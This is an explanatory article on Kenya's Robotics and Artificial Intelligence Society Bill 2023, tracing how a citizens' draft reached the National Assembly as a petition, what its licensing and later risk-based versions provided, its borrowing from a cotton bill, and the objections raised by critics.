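# Kenya's Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill 2023 and later AI bills in Parliament

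## How a citizens' draft law came before Parliament

The Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023 would have created a statutory professional body for robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) in Kenya, with power to register and license people and firms working in these fields. A small non-profit, the Robotics Society of Kenya (RSK), wrote the bill, which had no sponsor in Parliament. It reached the National Assembly, the larger of Kenya's two chambers, in November 2023 as an annex to a citizen's petition from Fred Sagwe, RSK's chief executive. The official record of debates, available on the parliamentary monitoring website Mzalendo as *The Hansard* (2023), lists the bill under "Petitions".

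The Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society, the body named in the draft's title, is separate from RSK and was never created. It is safest to call it "the proposed Society".

### RSK and its draft

RSK works mainly in education, and little of its work involves the companies that a licensing law would cover. In *Proposed Legislation for the Establishment of the Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, a letter posted to RSK's online group on 19 September 2023, Sagwe (2023) gives the group's mission as promoting computing through robotics, AI, chess and research. He signs as RSK's co-founder and chief executive, and as a classroom teacher at Shimo La Tewa School. RSK's flagship project is a solar-powered computer laboratory in a shipping container, for schools that have no computers and may have no electricity. The group also held a licence to host a one-day event in Mombasa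 about the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and had called on the Ministry of Education to set up robotics clubs.

Sagwe has continued to petition since then. In *Petition for Increased Government Funding and Legislative Support*, Sagwe (2024) asked for public money for technology education. In *Petition Regarding The Monopolization Of The Robotics Category*, Sagwe (2025) complained that the national school science fair shut out affordable robot kits.

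In the September 2023 letter, Sagwe cites a McKinsey estimate that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year in value across 63 uses. He also raises the fear that AI will put people out of work and invade their privacy. He gives the local example of Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises and paid them in cryptocurrency, which the Kenyan government had suspended that August. He also points to the European Union's AI Act, then still being negotiated, which he expected other countries to copy.

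These reasons support having some law on AI more strongly than they support this one. The complaint against Worldcoin was about a company's handling of biometric data, and the EU's Act places duties on suppliers and users of AI systems according to risk. Neither is an example of licensing a profession. Sagwe makes a more general case for a professional body, arguing that the proposed Society would uphold ethical standards and protect the public while encouraging research and collaboration.

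The draft is dated 4 September 2023, two weeks before the letter, but the Robotics Society of Kenya (RSK) kept editing it, so the date does not reliably show when the wording was written. One version of *The Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023* (2023) refers to a draft cybercrime amendment of 2025 but still ends with the September 2023 signature.

### How a draft becomes a bill

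Sagwe closes his letter by asking readers for "support in introducing this bill". He needed it because, under the *Standing Orders* (2023) of Kenya's National Assembly, the chamber's rules of procedure, only a member or a committee can submit a legislative proposal. The Speaker passes the proposal to the Clerk, the chamber's chief administrator, who puts it into proper form and advises whether it affects the counties, whether it involves public money and whether it fits the Constitution. A member's proposal then goes to the specialist committee for its subject, which has 30 days to recommend for or against going ahead. The Speaker then either stops the proposal or orders its publication, and it becomes a bill only when it is published.

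RSK's text would probably also have had to go to the Budget and Appropriations Committee, which takes the finance minister's views into account. Any proposal that deals with the appropriation of public money must go there first, and the draft, at least in its later version, let the proposed Society draw on funds from Parliament.

After publication, a bill waits for a short "maturity" period before its first reading, which is a formality. A committee then examines it and takes public comments. Members debate its principle at second reading, go through it clause by clause, and vote on the whole bill at third reading. A bill that does not need the other chamber's agreement then goes to the President for assent.

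The process can be slow. The *Bills Tracker, 2026* (2026) of Kenya's National Assembly lists a Sugar Bill dated 6 October 2022, which had its first reading that November and its third in September 2023. The bill went to the Senate the next month, and the Assembly was still dealing with the Senate's amendments on 1 August 2024.

The Senate represents Kenya's 47 counties and considers only bills that concern county governments. Such a bill can start in either the Senate or the National Assembly but must pass both. When the chambers disagree, a mediation committee with members from each tries to agree on a single text. In November 2023, according to the Hansard on Mzalendo, the Assembly rejected all the Senate's amendments to a bill on county funding and sent it to mediation.

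A bill lapses if it is unfinished when a Parliament's term ends, and a sponsor who wants to continue must start again in the next Parliament. Kenya's current Parliament, the thirteenth, was elected in August 2022 and runs until the election due in August 2027.

### The petition of 30 November 2023

A citizen without a sponsor can still petition Parliament under Article 119 of the Constitution, which gives every person the right to ask it to consider any matter within its authority. Parliament's public guidance page, *Petition to Parliament*, says that this includes enacting, amending or repealing a law.

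The *Petitions to Parliament (Procedure)* Act (Parliament of Kenya, 2012) lets a petitioner either find a member to present the petition or submit it directly to the Clerk, who has seven days to check that it meets the requirements. If it does, the Clerk forwards it to the Speaker for tabling. Sagwe submitted the petition directly, without a member's backing.

The Assembly's rules also require a petition to state whether the petitioner has already sought help from the responsible authorities and whether the matter is before a court, and to end with a clear request, called the "prayer". The rules bar attachments, except evidence of those earlier efforts or of court proceedings. They do not give an attached draft law any standing of its own.

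The Hansard shows that Speaker Moses Wetang'ula read the petition to the House on the afternoon of Thursday, 30 November 2023. DataGuidance's *Kenya* and Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya*, entries in two databases of new regulation, both date the announcement to 29 November.

Wetang'ula began by citing Article 119 and the rule that requires the Speaker to report petitions that no member has presented. He introduced Sagwe as RSK's representative and went through the reasons in the September letter, including Worldcoin and the EU's Act. He then read the prayer, which asked the Assembly to enact legislation establishing the proposed Society "as a professional body" to regulate, promote and facilitate robotics and AI practice. He found that the matter was within the House's authority and not pending before any court. He then committed the petition to the Public Petitions Committee, which examines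 citizens' petitions, and reminded it of its duty to report to the House and the petitioner.

The rules allow up to half an hour of comments at this point. Members had two petitions to discuss, and most of them preferred the other, on hardship allowances in Chepalungu sub-county. Those who took up Sagwe's spoke about AI and robots in general:

- Rachael Nyamai said that banks, marketers and security firms were using AI with little regulation, sometimes taking people's data without their notice.
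- Robert Pukose, a doctor, wanted a law to settle who pays when a surgical robot injures a patient.
- Beatrice Elachi recalled the conflict in Kericho when machines arrived to do people's work, and asked for more research.
- Yusuf Hassan warned that many jobs would disappear and said that Kenya should not be caught napping.

None of them discussed whether people who work in AI should need a licence. George Murugara came closest to discussing the petition itself, but he said only that he did not have much to add and that the committee should find out whether robotics would benefit the economy.

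The committee had 90 days to report on the petition. The National Assembly's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026) lists it as No. 75 of 2023, with the report due on 29 February 2024. The committee tabled its report on 3 December 2025, 21 months late.

Other occupational groups were petitioning for laws at the same time as RSK. Besides Petition 75, the Assembly received petitions for laws on credit professionals, geophysicists and bankers in the eight weeks up to 30 November 2023. The geophysicists' petition came from the chair of their own society, and the bankers' from people representing the profession.

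### What a petition can produce

A petition to Kenya's National Assembly leads to a report by its Public Petitions Committee. The Assembly's *Report on Consideration of Public Petition No. 19 of 2025* (2026) sets out the committee's terms of reference, which are to consider petitions, make recommendations on what the petitioners ask for, say whether the House should debate the findings, and report. The committee cannot enact laws, and the House does not have to debate its findings.

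That 2026 report is a fair example of what petitions usually achieve. The petition came from an association of computer science teachers. Fred Ondieki, who argued it, is almost certainly Sagwe, whose full name is Fred Ondieki Sagwe and whose complaint about the science fair reappears in the petition. He wanted a national funding framework for science and robotics teaching, and he wanted the curriculum institute to be instructed to add practical work in AI. The committee found that reforms already under way covered several of these points. It recommended continued strengthening of teaching, and monitoring by the Ministry of Education.

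When the House adopts a committee's report, the recommendations gain political weight but do not become law. On 30 November Murugara complained that an earlier petition of his, on hardship status for his constituency, had not been implemented even though the House had passed it. Adoption took two and a half years for a 2023 petition to ban TikTok. The committee reported in September 2024, and the House adopted the report in February 2026.

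A petition can still lead to a bill if someone with the right to propose one takes up the idea. In principle, the Public Petitions Committee could have done this for Petition 75, since the rules let committees submit proposals for bills and exempt them from the scrutiny that a member's proposal must pass before publication. Even then, the draft would only have been at the start of the process for bills.

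### Why people took it for a bill

DataGuidance's headline described the bill as "introduced to National Assembly", and Digital Policy Alert also listed it as introduced. In February 2024, WeeTracker's *Kenya's Attempt To Control AI Has Not Gone Down Well* (2024) presented a private group's text as the country's own attempt at regulation. Six months later, the law firm Clyde & Co's briefing *Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill* (2024) discussed the bill's "enactment" and called it a pivotal step.

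RSK's draft had not been "introduced" in the parliamentary sense. It was not published as a bill, read a first time, committed to committees or opened for public comment. For comparison, a bill sponsored by the majority leader in the Assembly in December 2023, within days of Petition 75, went through all of these steps, according to the chronology in the High Court of Kenya's *Apiyo v Attorney General & 2 others* (2024).

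The draft was easy to mistake for a real bill. It has "Bill" in its title and opens with the words of enactment used in real bills, and Hansard's heading for the item is "Enactment of" the bill. Sagwe added to the confusion by writing that RSK "has introduced a bill" to both chambers, in the same letter in which he asks for help with introducing the text. In February 2024 the Assembly's Departmental Committee on Communication, Information and Innovation (the ICT Committee) heard technology experts attack the draft, although the petition was before a different committee. The ICT Committee's chair, John Kiarie, spoke of public participation as though a bill were coming.

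NACOSTI's *Why AI and Robotics Sector Needs Smart Regulations Urgently* (2024), an opinion piece on the website of the state's science and technology commission, correctly calls the text a public petition proposing a draft bill. In July 2024, when members of a Kenyan technology policy mailing list were organising to "kill" the bill, one of them replied in *Kill the Kenya Robotics And Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023* (Kivuva, 2024) that Parliament had no such bill, only a petition it had yet to consider. The difference mattered to opponents because, unlike a bill, the text would not move towards a vote unless a member or a committee adopted it.

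The second confusion was between RSK and the proposed Society. DataGuidance reported that the bill would establish RSK as the regulator, and Digital Policy Alert put RSK's initials after the proposed Society's name. On that reading, a private group was asking Parliament to give it power over its own field, including a licensing rule enforced with fines and prison.

The Kenyan newspaper Business Daily made the same error and corrected it in an editor's note, which survives in a copy of the article on its sister site Mwanaspoti, *Why IT experts want State to reject the new robotics bill* (2024). The newspaper explained that RSK already exists and that the draft would create a new body, which alone would have regulatory powers. It also apologised to Sagwe and his team. RSK was again partly at fault, since Sagwe's letter lists its enclosure as a proposed bill "for the Establishment of the Robotics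 Society of Kenya".

### Kenyan law on AI in 2023

Kenya had no AI statute when Sagwe petitioned, but several existing laws applied to AI. The most important was the Data Protection Act, 2019. It requires organisations to have a lawful basis for handling personal data, and it created a Data Commissioner to enforce the rules. It also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions about them made by a machine alone, such as an automated refusal of credit. Much of what Nyamai described to the House, and the core of the Worldcoin complaint, fell under this Act.

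The Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act, 2018 punishes offences such as unauthorised access to computer systems, whether or not the offender uses AI. RSK's later version of the draft names both Acts in its part on regulation but attaches no rule to either. The Science, Technology and Innovation Act, 2013 requires researchers, who could include those working on AI, to obtain a licence from NACOSTI.

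These laws left gaps, and a later Senate bill sets out to fill those in the data protection and science Acts, according to *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI* (Nyarangi, 2026). Pukose's surgical robot, for example, could injure a patient without any misuse of data, and the general law of negligence would then have determined who pays. RSK's draft would also have required people to hold a professional licence to build or sell an AI system, which none of the three Acts did.

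## What the draft would have created and whom it would have licensed

Reporters and lawyers who described RSK's draft in 2023 and 2024 said it included a licence requirement. The copy on Google Docs, *The Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023*, has no such requirement and cites a draft law from 2025. The two texts are easy to confuse because they share a title and much of their structure. Here, "the licensing version" means the text described in 2023 and 2024, and "the later version" means the Google Docs copy.

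### Which version Parliament received

Parliament almost certainly received the version of the bill that required licences. DataGuidance summarised the draft named in the petition and linked to a copy. It would have required anyone in the business of robotics or AI to register with the new regulator and pay for a licence. Those who did not register would have faced a fine of up to KSh 1 million (about $6,500), up to two years in prison, or both. Mwanaspoti gave the same terms in February 2024, and Clyde & Co gave the same penalty that August. TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI and robotics bill proposes a $6,250 fine for unregistered entities* quotes part of the licensing clause.

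Techpoint Africa's *Kenya’s AI bill, reportedly proposing a 2-year jail term for unlicensed businesses* said that the bill did not contain the fine and prison term TechCabal had reported. Either the writer missed the clause or a second text was already circulating. The second explanation is plausible, because Techpoint Africa also describes a body that would regulate the Internet of Things (everyday devices connected to the internet), which the later version never mentions.

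In July 2024, opponents in the mailing-list thread that Kivuva replied to shared a PDF of the draft through the code-hosting site GitHub. Its file name is nearly identical to that of the attachment Sagwe sent out in September 2023, which suggests that people were still sharing RSK's original file, although the contents may differ.

### Six office bearers and their powers

In both versions the proposed Society consists of six office bearers: a national chairperson and vice-chairperson, a secretary, an organising secretary, a treasurer and an assistant treasurer. A hostile blog post, *The Kenya Robotics and AI Society Bill 2023*, lists the qualifications for office in the licensing version. Candidates need no knowledge of robotics or AI, but they must be Kenyan citizens with a secondary school certificate and three years' management experience, and must meet the Constitution's integrity rules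 for leaders.

The later version still requires the school certificate and adds a university degree in a relevant field "with a focus or specialization" in AI and robotics. That might have left few people eligible. Elizabeth Mutua, a computing lecturer, told MPs in February 2024 that no Kenyan university offered a degree in AI, according to Mwanaspoti, and one of the draft's stated aims is to create such degrees.

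Office bearers would serve for three years, renewable once. Clause 7 lists their posts without giving anyone the power to fill them. Clause 11 lets the proposed Society appoint its own officers, but the Society could not use that power until the first six office bearers were in place. The draft gives RSK no role in choosing them and names it only at the signature.

The six would have had wide powers. In both DataGuidance's summary and the later version, the main ones are to regulate and promote the industry, enforce standards and codes of practice, carry out "surveillance and inspections", and advise the government. The later version also provides for a code of conduct for members and requires the proposed Society to work on industry standards with other public bodies, including the Data Commissioner's office, the communications regulator and the Kenya Bureau of Standards. It has no rules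 on when inspectors could enter a business or what they could demand to see.

Under the later version, the Society would get its money from Parliament, from fees, and from donations, grants and loans approved by the finance minister. It would set its members' pay in consultation with the state's Salaries and Remuneration Commission. It would have to keep accounts and publish a yearly report, but the clause headed "Accounts and Audit" does not provide for an auditor.

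### Whom the licensing rule covered

The later version defines "practitioners" as "any individual or entity involved in the field of robotics and AI", which could include a teacher who runs a robot club or a bank that buys software to detect fraud. The definition has almost no effect because the word appears again only in two of the draft's objects, on collaboration and research, and no clause places a duty on practitioners.

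The registration clause in the licensing version, as the blog post quotes it, instead forbids anyone to carry out "the business of a robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) society or association" without registering. Read literally, that covers organisations like RSK but not software companies or freelance developers.

Most readers thought the draft reached much further. ICJ Kenya's *Artificial Intelligence*, an article by the acting head of the Kenyan section of the International Commission of Jurists, interprets it as barring non-members from working on robotics or AI. The article compares the proposed Society to the Law Society of Kenya, which oversees legal practice. The opinion piece on NACOSTI's website objects that the draft would restrict research as well as practice.

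These wider readings probably rest on the separate licensing clause. TechCabal quotes the clause's penalty and its rule on conditions, but none of these accounts quotes its opening words, which would show which activities needed a licence. The best guide is DataGuidance's summary, "any person or entity involved in the business of robotics or AI". That wording clearly covers companies and probably covers freelancers, but it is unclear whether it covers a university researcher with nothing to sell.

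According to the blog post, licences would have needed yearly renewal, and the proposed Society could have refused or revoked them if the holder failed to meet its conditions. The Society would also have set a membership fee. None of the quoted provisions requires licence holders to pass an examination or hold a minimum qualification. In this respect the draft was looser than an earlier bill on ICT practitioners, which Parliament passed in June 2022 and President Uhuru Kenyatta declined to sign. That bill would have required a degree, according to TechCabal.

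### The match with a cotton bill

Much of RSK's wording also appears in a bill about cotton. Mzalendo's *The Cotton Industry Development Bill, 2023* (2023) reproduces Senator Beth Syengo's bill to create a board that would regulate and promote the industry. The government printer published the bill in February 2023, and Mzalendo dates its third reading to 1 August, about five weeks before the date on RSK's draft.

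Clauses 4 to 14 of the two texts cover the same subjects in the same order, with "Society" in place of "Board". Most of the wording is also the same, except in clause 7, where RSK inserted its six office bearers. The licensing provisions match too, as the quotations from the licensing version show.

| Provision | Cotton bill | RSK's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Products (clause 11) | Regulate the marketing and export of "cotton products and by-products" | Regulate robotics and AI "by-products" |
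| Information (clause 11) | Ensure "maximisation of yields by cotton farmers" | Ensure "maximisation of gains" from robotics and AI for the general populace |
| Registration | Covers a cotton grower, ginner, "cooperative society or cotton association" | Covers a robotics and AI "society or association" |
| Licence conditions | A county official grants the licence and sets its terms | The proposed Society grants the licence, but a county official sets its terms |
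| Trading without a licence | Up to KSh 1 million or twice the value of the cotton, two years in prison, or both | Up to KSh 1 million, two years in prison, or both |
| Other offences | At least KSh 20,000 or up to twice the value of the cotton, six months in prison, or both | At least KSh 20,000, six months in prison, or both |

In the cotton bill's version of the registration clause, "society or association" comes at the end of a list that begins with growers and ginners. RSK's clause leaves out the first part of the list, so it no longer mentions ordinary businesses. The penalty for other offences lost its upper limit in a similar way, because the cotton bill's only cap depended on the value of the crop.

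Some of the overlap could be standard drafting, since laws that create public bodies tend to use stock clauses on seals, offices and contracts. Shared mistakes are harder to explain this way. In clause 10 of both texts, the list of reasons for losing office jumps from paragraph (e) to paragraph (g). In clause 11, the later version jumps from (c) to (g), leaving out the three paragraphs that cover cotton products, imports and exports, and marketing in the cotton bill.

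In February 2024, Ali Hussein, a technology consultant, complained in a mailing-list thread about the Mwanaspoti article that the draft still contained "Agriculture and Cotton Industry jargon". The later version no longer mentions cotton, so someone must have removed the references after that, but it still mentions "by-products".

This comparison is based only on the texts, and RSK may have worked from another bill with the same wording. RSK has named a different model. The Mount Kenya Times' *House Committee Considers Petition On The Proposed Enactment* reports that Sagwe told the Public Petitions Committee that RSK was borrowing from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. Neither the GDPR nor the EU's AI Act licenses a profession.

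### Defects in the later version

Replacing "Board" with "Society" caused trouble because a board is a small group that runs an organisation, while a professional society also includes the people who belong to it. The later version defines "Society" twice, the second time as "the Society of Directors of the Society". It uses "member" both for the six office bearers and for any Kenyan who joins. Read literally, it entitles every member to pay and requires half of the entire membership for a valid meeting.

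Several other provisions do not work:

- Under clause 10(b), a member who becomes "an officer, agent or member of staff" must leave office. In the cotton bill this keeps board members separate from employees. In RSK's draft every member under clause 7 is an office bearer, so all six would lose their seats on taking them up.
- A chief executive must convene the meetings, but RSK left out the cotton bill's clauses that create the post.
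- Five members other than the chairperson must sign a request for a special meeting. The cotton board would have had eleven members. In a body of six, the request needs everyone except the chairperson.
- An office bearer who fails to declare a private interest faces up to seven years in prison. The sentence that creates the duty to declare it is missing.

RSK's edits also removed most of the outside control over the regulator. Under the cotton bill, the President appoints the chairperson, a minister decides the members' pay, and the Auditor-General examines the accounts every year. The later version has none of these safeguards, and it drops the rule barring members of Parliament and county assemblies from the board.

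Clause 20 requires the government to set up a national robotics and AI commission to develop and implement "policies and regulations" for the field. The proposed Society would already regulate the industry and enforce its standards, and no clause divides the work between the two. Clause 22 adds unnamed "independent national supervisory bodies for enforcement", and Clause 21 lets each county pass its own law on registering the industry. A company could therefore have had to deal with three kinds of national regulator and up to 47 county laws.

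### What the later version added

Clause 23 of the later version replaces the licence with free individual membership for every Kenyan. Partnerships, sponsors and patrons pay a fee. No clause bars a person or company from working without joining, or penalises them for it. One sentence left over from the old registration system lets the public inspect "the register", but nothing now requires the proposed Society to keep one.

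The later version instead regulates AI systems, which clause 22 sorts into three levels of risk. At the high-risk level, the clause first bans facial recognition in public spaces, social scoring (ranking people by their conduct) and AI that manipulates behaviour. Other high-risk systems need risk assessments, human oversight, checks for bias and poor data, transparency measures and records. At the moderate level, users must be told that they are dealing with AI and what it is for, and there must be safeguards against known risks. Low-risk systems face "minimal regulations".

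The clause reads like notes on the EU's AI Act. One of its provisions is "Takes effect in two years, allowing time for adaptation". The clause gives no test for which level a system belongs to, does not identify who must carry out each duty, and sets no penalty for using a banned system.

RSK probably added the risk levels after August 2024, when Clyde & Co compared the draft with the EU's Act and found that it lacked "detailed risk-based categorisation". None of the other accounts of the licensing version mentions the bans, which would have been among its most newsworthy provisions.

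The draft's objects are harder to date. The later version has 30 of them, including promoting a universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to every citizen), state-funded chess clubs, a data centre in every county and the use of blockchain to manage public treasuries. The blog post attacks the licensing version under more than a dozen headings but mentions none of these, though they would have been easy to criticise. They were therefore probably added later, but the evidence is weak, and chess was already part of RSK's mission when Sagwe wrote his letter in 2023.

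Another of the draft's objects is to build RSK's solar-powered container laboratories. A third is to direct government grants to start-ups, community groups and non-governmental initiatives working in AI and robotics, a description that fits RSK. Objects state a law's purpose, so these would not by themselves have entitled RSK to money. But RSK was asking Parliament to write RSK's own programme into a law meant for the whole industry.

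### A two-person firm

Suppose two people in Nakuru sell a crop-disease app. A farmer photographs a maize leaf, and the app names the likely disease and suggests a treatment.

Under the licensing version, as DataGuidance and the blog post describe it, the founders would have to register, pay for a licence and renew it every year. They would also have to follow the proposed Society's standards and accept its inspections. If they sold the app without registering, they would risk a fine of up to KSh 1 million, two years in prison, or both.

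The quoted provisions do not make clear whether one licence covers the firm or each founder needs one, including a founder who only handles sales. It is also unclear whether a freelancer who labels leaf photographs is in the business of AI, or whether a foreign company that supplies the underlying image-recognition model needs a Kenyan licence. The proposed Society would grant the licence, but on terms that "the county executive committee member", the county equivalent of a minister, considered appropriate. The quoted wording does not identify which member, or which county if the app sells across Kenya. If the founders were refused a licence, they might have nowhere to appeal. The cotton bill allows appeals as far as the High Court, but RSK's draft has no clear appeal process, according to the blog post.

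A licence also would not show whether the app works, because none of the quoted licensing terms requires a test of its accuracy. A farmer could lose a harvest because of a wrong diagnosis. The proposed Society could have written a standard on accuracy, but it would have had no duty to do so.

Under the later version, the founders could sell the app without a licence. They could join the proposed Society for free as individuals, or stay out. Their duties would depend on the app's level of risk, which the draft gives them no way to determine. If the app were low-risk, they would have almost nothing to do. At the moderate level, they would have to tell farmers that the diagnosis comes from AI and guard against known errors. At the high level, they would also need a formal risk assessment, human oversight and records, which is a lot of work for two people. The Senate's 2026 bill is clearer about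 the level of risk, because it treats agriculture as a critical sector. The founders might still have to register somewhere, since clause 21 would let every county, including Nakuru, write its own rules.

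## Objections, replies and the end of the petition

Critics objected to RSK's draft mainly in February 2024, after a session of the ICT Committee, and again between late June and August that year. They were almost certainly reading the licensing version, so their objections should be checked against that text.

### The session of 6 February 2024

The ICT Committee held the session to mark International Safer Internet Day. Alex Gakuru, who directs the Center for Law in Information Technology and lectures at the Kenya School of Law, led a delegation from the American Chamber of Commerce, a business group. According to Mwanaspoti, he told the MPs that the text came from Petition 75 and was with the Public Petitions Committee. He said the text would "spell a national disaster" and take Kenya back years, and he asked for it to be withdrawn until stakeholders had been heard.

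Elizabeth Mutua, the computing lecturer, said Kenya had no publicly available data sets for building AI and no legal framework for it. She also thought the draft ignored the revision of university courses and was unclear about the place of women in the field. Her point about education was only partly fair, because the licensing version provided for a national training programme, according to the blog post *The Kenya Robotics and AI Society Bill 2023*.

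John Kiarie, the committee's chair, replied that it would take these concerns into account during public participation. He wanted an "overarching law" that would reduce the risks of AI without stifling innovation. His examples of past trouble were Worldcoin and the claims that Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, had meddled in Kenya's 2013 presidential election. He also said his committee was working on laws for emerging technologies. The newspaper does not report him defending RSK's text.

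### Consultation and policy

The experts complained that RSK had not involved people in AI and robotics at any stage. A post on the mailing list of KICTANet, a Kenyan technology policy network, gives some support for this. Ten weeks after the Speaker read the petition to the House, Waudo Siganga wrote in the thread about the Mwanaspoti article that he had not heard of the bill and asked for a copy.

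Sagwe had at least posted the draft to RSK's own online group in September 2023. His covering letter repeated the World Economic Forum's advice to involve experts from the most diverse backgrounds possible. Petitioners do not have to consult an industry, but a body with power over a whole field needed wider support, from beyond that group.

Kiarie's promise of public participation was only a partial answer. Comments on a published bill can change its clauses, but they come after someone has chosen the basic approach, in this case a licensing body.

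Gakuru's second complaint was that the draft was not based on any policy. Antony Ndolo and Lynda Ouma made a similar point in the opinion piece of 2 August 2024 that NACOSTI republished. They argued that a regulator presupposes a mature industry, while Kenya's was still short of infrastructure and expertise and faced high costs. They noted that Kenya ranked 101st in the 2023 Government AI Readiness Index.

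One critic took a more favourable view of Kenya's position in AI. Kiprono (2024), then acting head of ICJ Kenya, wrote *Kenya's AI regulatory model must consider global trends, human rights* two days after the committee session. The full text on ICJ Kenya's website counts the country among Africa's leaders in AI. Either view can support an argument against licensing, because a weak industry might not survive the cost and a strong one had grown without licensing.

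Both views allow for some regulation. Ndolo and Ouma call for "smart regulations urgently" in their headline, and they propose bias audits, ethics boards, clear documentation of AI systems and remedies for consumers. They object to having one regulator for the whole field. Their claim that the draft mirrors laws from the Global North is less convincing, because the draft's licensing rules match those in a Kenyan cotton bill.

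### Offices and fees without rules for AI

Gakuru said that the draft "simply creates offices and taxes" and does not deal with AI. (TechCabal, citing Business Daily, attributes the remark to Mutua, but the Business Daily report that Mwanaspoti carries attributes it to Gakuru.) "Taxes" is a loose term for the licence and membership fees in the draft, though the difference might not have mattered to a firm that had to pay them.

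The rest of the objection is strong. None of the powers that DataGuidance lists governs what an AI system may or may not do. A lender with a valid licence could have used a credit model that discriminated against women without breaking the licensing rule.

A defender could reply that Parliament often leaves technical rules to a regulator, which can update them faster than Parliament can amend a law. That is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but it depends on the regulator's expertise, and the licensing version of the bill let people with no technical training hold all six offices.

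Gakuru also said the draft was aimed largely at robotics, but its text gives the proposed Society the same powers over AI as over robotics.

Ndolo and Ouma also argued that the proposed Society would duplicate existing work. In the article on NACOSTI's website, they say that ministries, companies, educational institutions and NGOs were already raising awareness and training people, and that taxpayers would pay for the same work twice. NACOSTI had some stake in this argument because it licenses research. But the overlap was real, and RSK made it worse by also asking for a national commission to write policies and regulations.

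### Small developers and a varied workforce

AI Kenya, a private initiative that supports data science, called the draft a serious threat to innovation, according to WeeTracker. On 28 June 2024 She Code Africa Nairobi, a group for women in technology, hosted an online discussion of RSK's draft and a separate ICT bill. In the mailing-list thread that Kivuva replied to, Maryanne Njuguna wrote that technology practitioners and young people took part and all agreed to push to "kill these bills before they kill the tech sector". She did not say which clauses had persuaded them.

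None of these critics estimated the cost, and nobody could have done so reliably because the draft left the fees to be set later. Still, a fee and a yearly renewal would have been a heavier burden for a freelancer than for a bank. The possible prison sentence might also have discouraged people from selling a small product to test demand.

TechCabal compared the draft to the earlier ICT practitioners bill, which critics said shut out self-taught workers and added expensive paperwork for freelancers. The quoted terms of RSK's draft did not require a degree, so only the complaint about paperwork clearly applies to it. The blog post's example of a young coder who becomes a criminal by working on AI in a garage is also doubtful, because the licensing rule probably did not cover hobbyists.

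Kiprono objected to licensing AI work as a profession. He pointed out that machine-learning engineers, project managers, data-entry staff and developers do very different jobs. He argued that AI workers cannot be sorted by education, certification and continuing training the way lawyers and doctors can.

RSK's draft avoided part of this problem by setting no professional standard for a licence, but customers then could not have used the licence to judge the holder's competence. If the proposed Society had later added a test, it would have faced Kiprono's difficulty, because no single examination suits both a data-entry clerk and an engineer. Kiprono would rather make developers liable for the damage their systems cause, with stricter liability for high-risk products. This would remove the need to decide who counts as an AI professional.

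### Careless drafting

Gakuru told the ICT Committee that the draft was badly written and could face a court challenge if it was not amended. Ali Hussein, who had spotted the leftover cotton terms, asked on the KICTANet list how people who had not checked their own document could expect anyone to trust them with AI.

The law firm Clyde & Co welcomed the draft but called its definitions "overly simplistic". The draft defines AI as the ability of machines to do tasks "typically associated with human intelligence", such as learning and problem-solving. Clyde & Co found this too broad and vague. That is a serious fault in a law with a prison term, because a spam filter or a route planner could fall within the definition. The firm also complained that the definition of robotics leaves out cognitive psychology and ethics. This matters much less, because adding them would not help anyone work out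 whether they needed a licence.

Bad drafting is a weak reason to reject an idea, since parliamentary staff put proposals into proper form before publication. They could have removed the cotton terms and renumbered the paragraphs, but someone would still have had to decide who needed a licence and who would choose the first office bearers.

### A profession seeking to regulate itself

The Public Petitions Committee heard RSK at a session chaired by Ernest Kagesi, the MP for Vihiga. The Mount Kenya Times reports that members asked whether the industry was trying to cover up harm it had already done. Marwa Kitayama, the MP for Kuria East, wondered if there was "more to this bill than meets the eye", since people rarely propose to regulate themselves. He asked Sagwe what harm AI had caused in Kenya to make RSK want regulation.

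Sagwe opened by arguing that the field was changing quickly and that a law could strengthen the profession without necessarily curtailing innovation. He told Kitayama that RSK was borrowing from the GDPR to protect a young industry, and that oversight was needed to make people follow data protection law and similar rules.

This did not answer Kitayama's question because, at least in the newspaper's account, Sagwe named no harm. The GDPR was also a poor model to cite, since Kenya already had a Data Commissioner to enforce similar rules. His general point about oversight was better, because some risks from robots and AI, such as physical injury, have little to do with personal data, and a body with the right expertise could have helped deal with them.

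Kitayama was probably wrong to call such proposals rare, since petitions from bankers and geophysicists reached the Assembly within weeks of RSK's. An occupation can have ordinary reasons to want a licensing law, which brings status and can keep competitors out. Ndolo and Ouma had the second motive in mind when they criticised the draft as "gatekeeping".

The draft gave little protection against gatekeeping, since people who were refused a licence would have had no clear way to appeal. The qualifications for office did not bar RSK's leaders from seeking the first posts, though there is no evidence that they planned to.

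### The case for the draft

Clyde & Co made the fullest favourable case by anyone outside RSK in a note of August 2024. The firm expected a single regulator to bring clear operating standards and thought oversight would increase public trust in AI. In its view, companies could then invest in Kenyan health care, farming and manufacturing knowing that ethical safeguards were in place. It also welcomed the planned research centres and training.

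Some of this depends on safeguards that the draft did not clearly contain. The note says the bill would protect privacy, prevent bias in algorithms and bring in regular audits, but it quotes no clause for any of these. The powers to set standards and carry out inspections could have led to such rules but did not guarantee them. The note also reports experts' fears that strict controls would hold back innovation, and it ends by calling for "a more balanced approach". It is better read as support for having a regulator than for RSK's text.

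Legal scholars also appraised the draft. *The Proposed Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Kenya* (2024) appeared in the Journal of Conflict Management and Sustainable Development that April. Its title uses the name "Association Bill" for the text, another sign of how easily people confused the bodies involved.

RSK's own best reply may be the later version of its draft. Dropping the licence removes the main threat to small developers, and the risk levels are at least an attempt at rules for AI. Several other provisions in *The Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023* correspond to complaints from 2024:

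- Mutua said that Kenya lacked public data sets, and the later version aims to create and expand data sets in African languages.
- Gakuru said that there was no policy behind the draft, and the later version calls for a national AI strategy with goals, timelines and resources.
- Critics said that RSK had consulted nobody, and the later version promises a "sandbox" policy, usually a scheme for testing new products under supervision, written with government, industry, academics and civil society.

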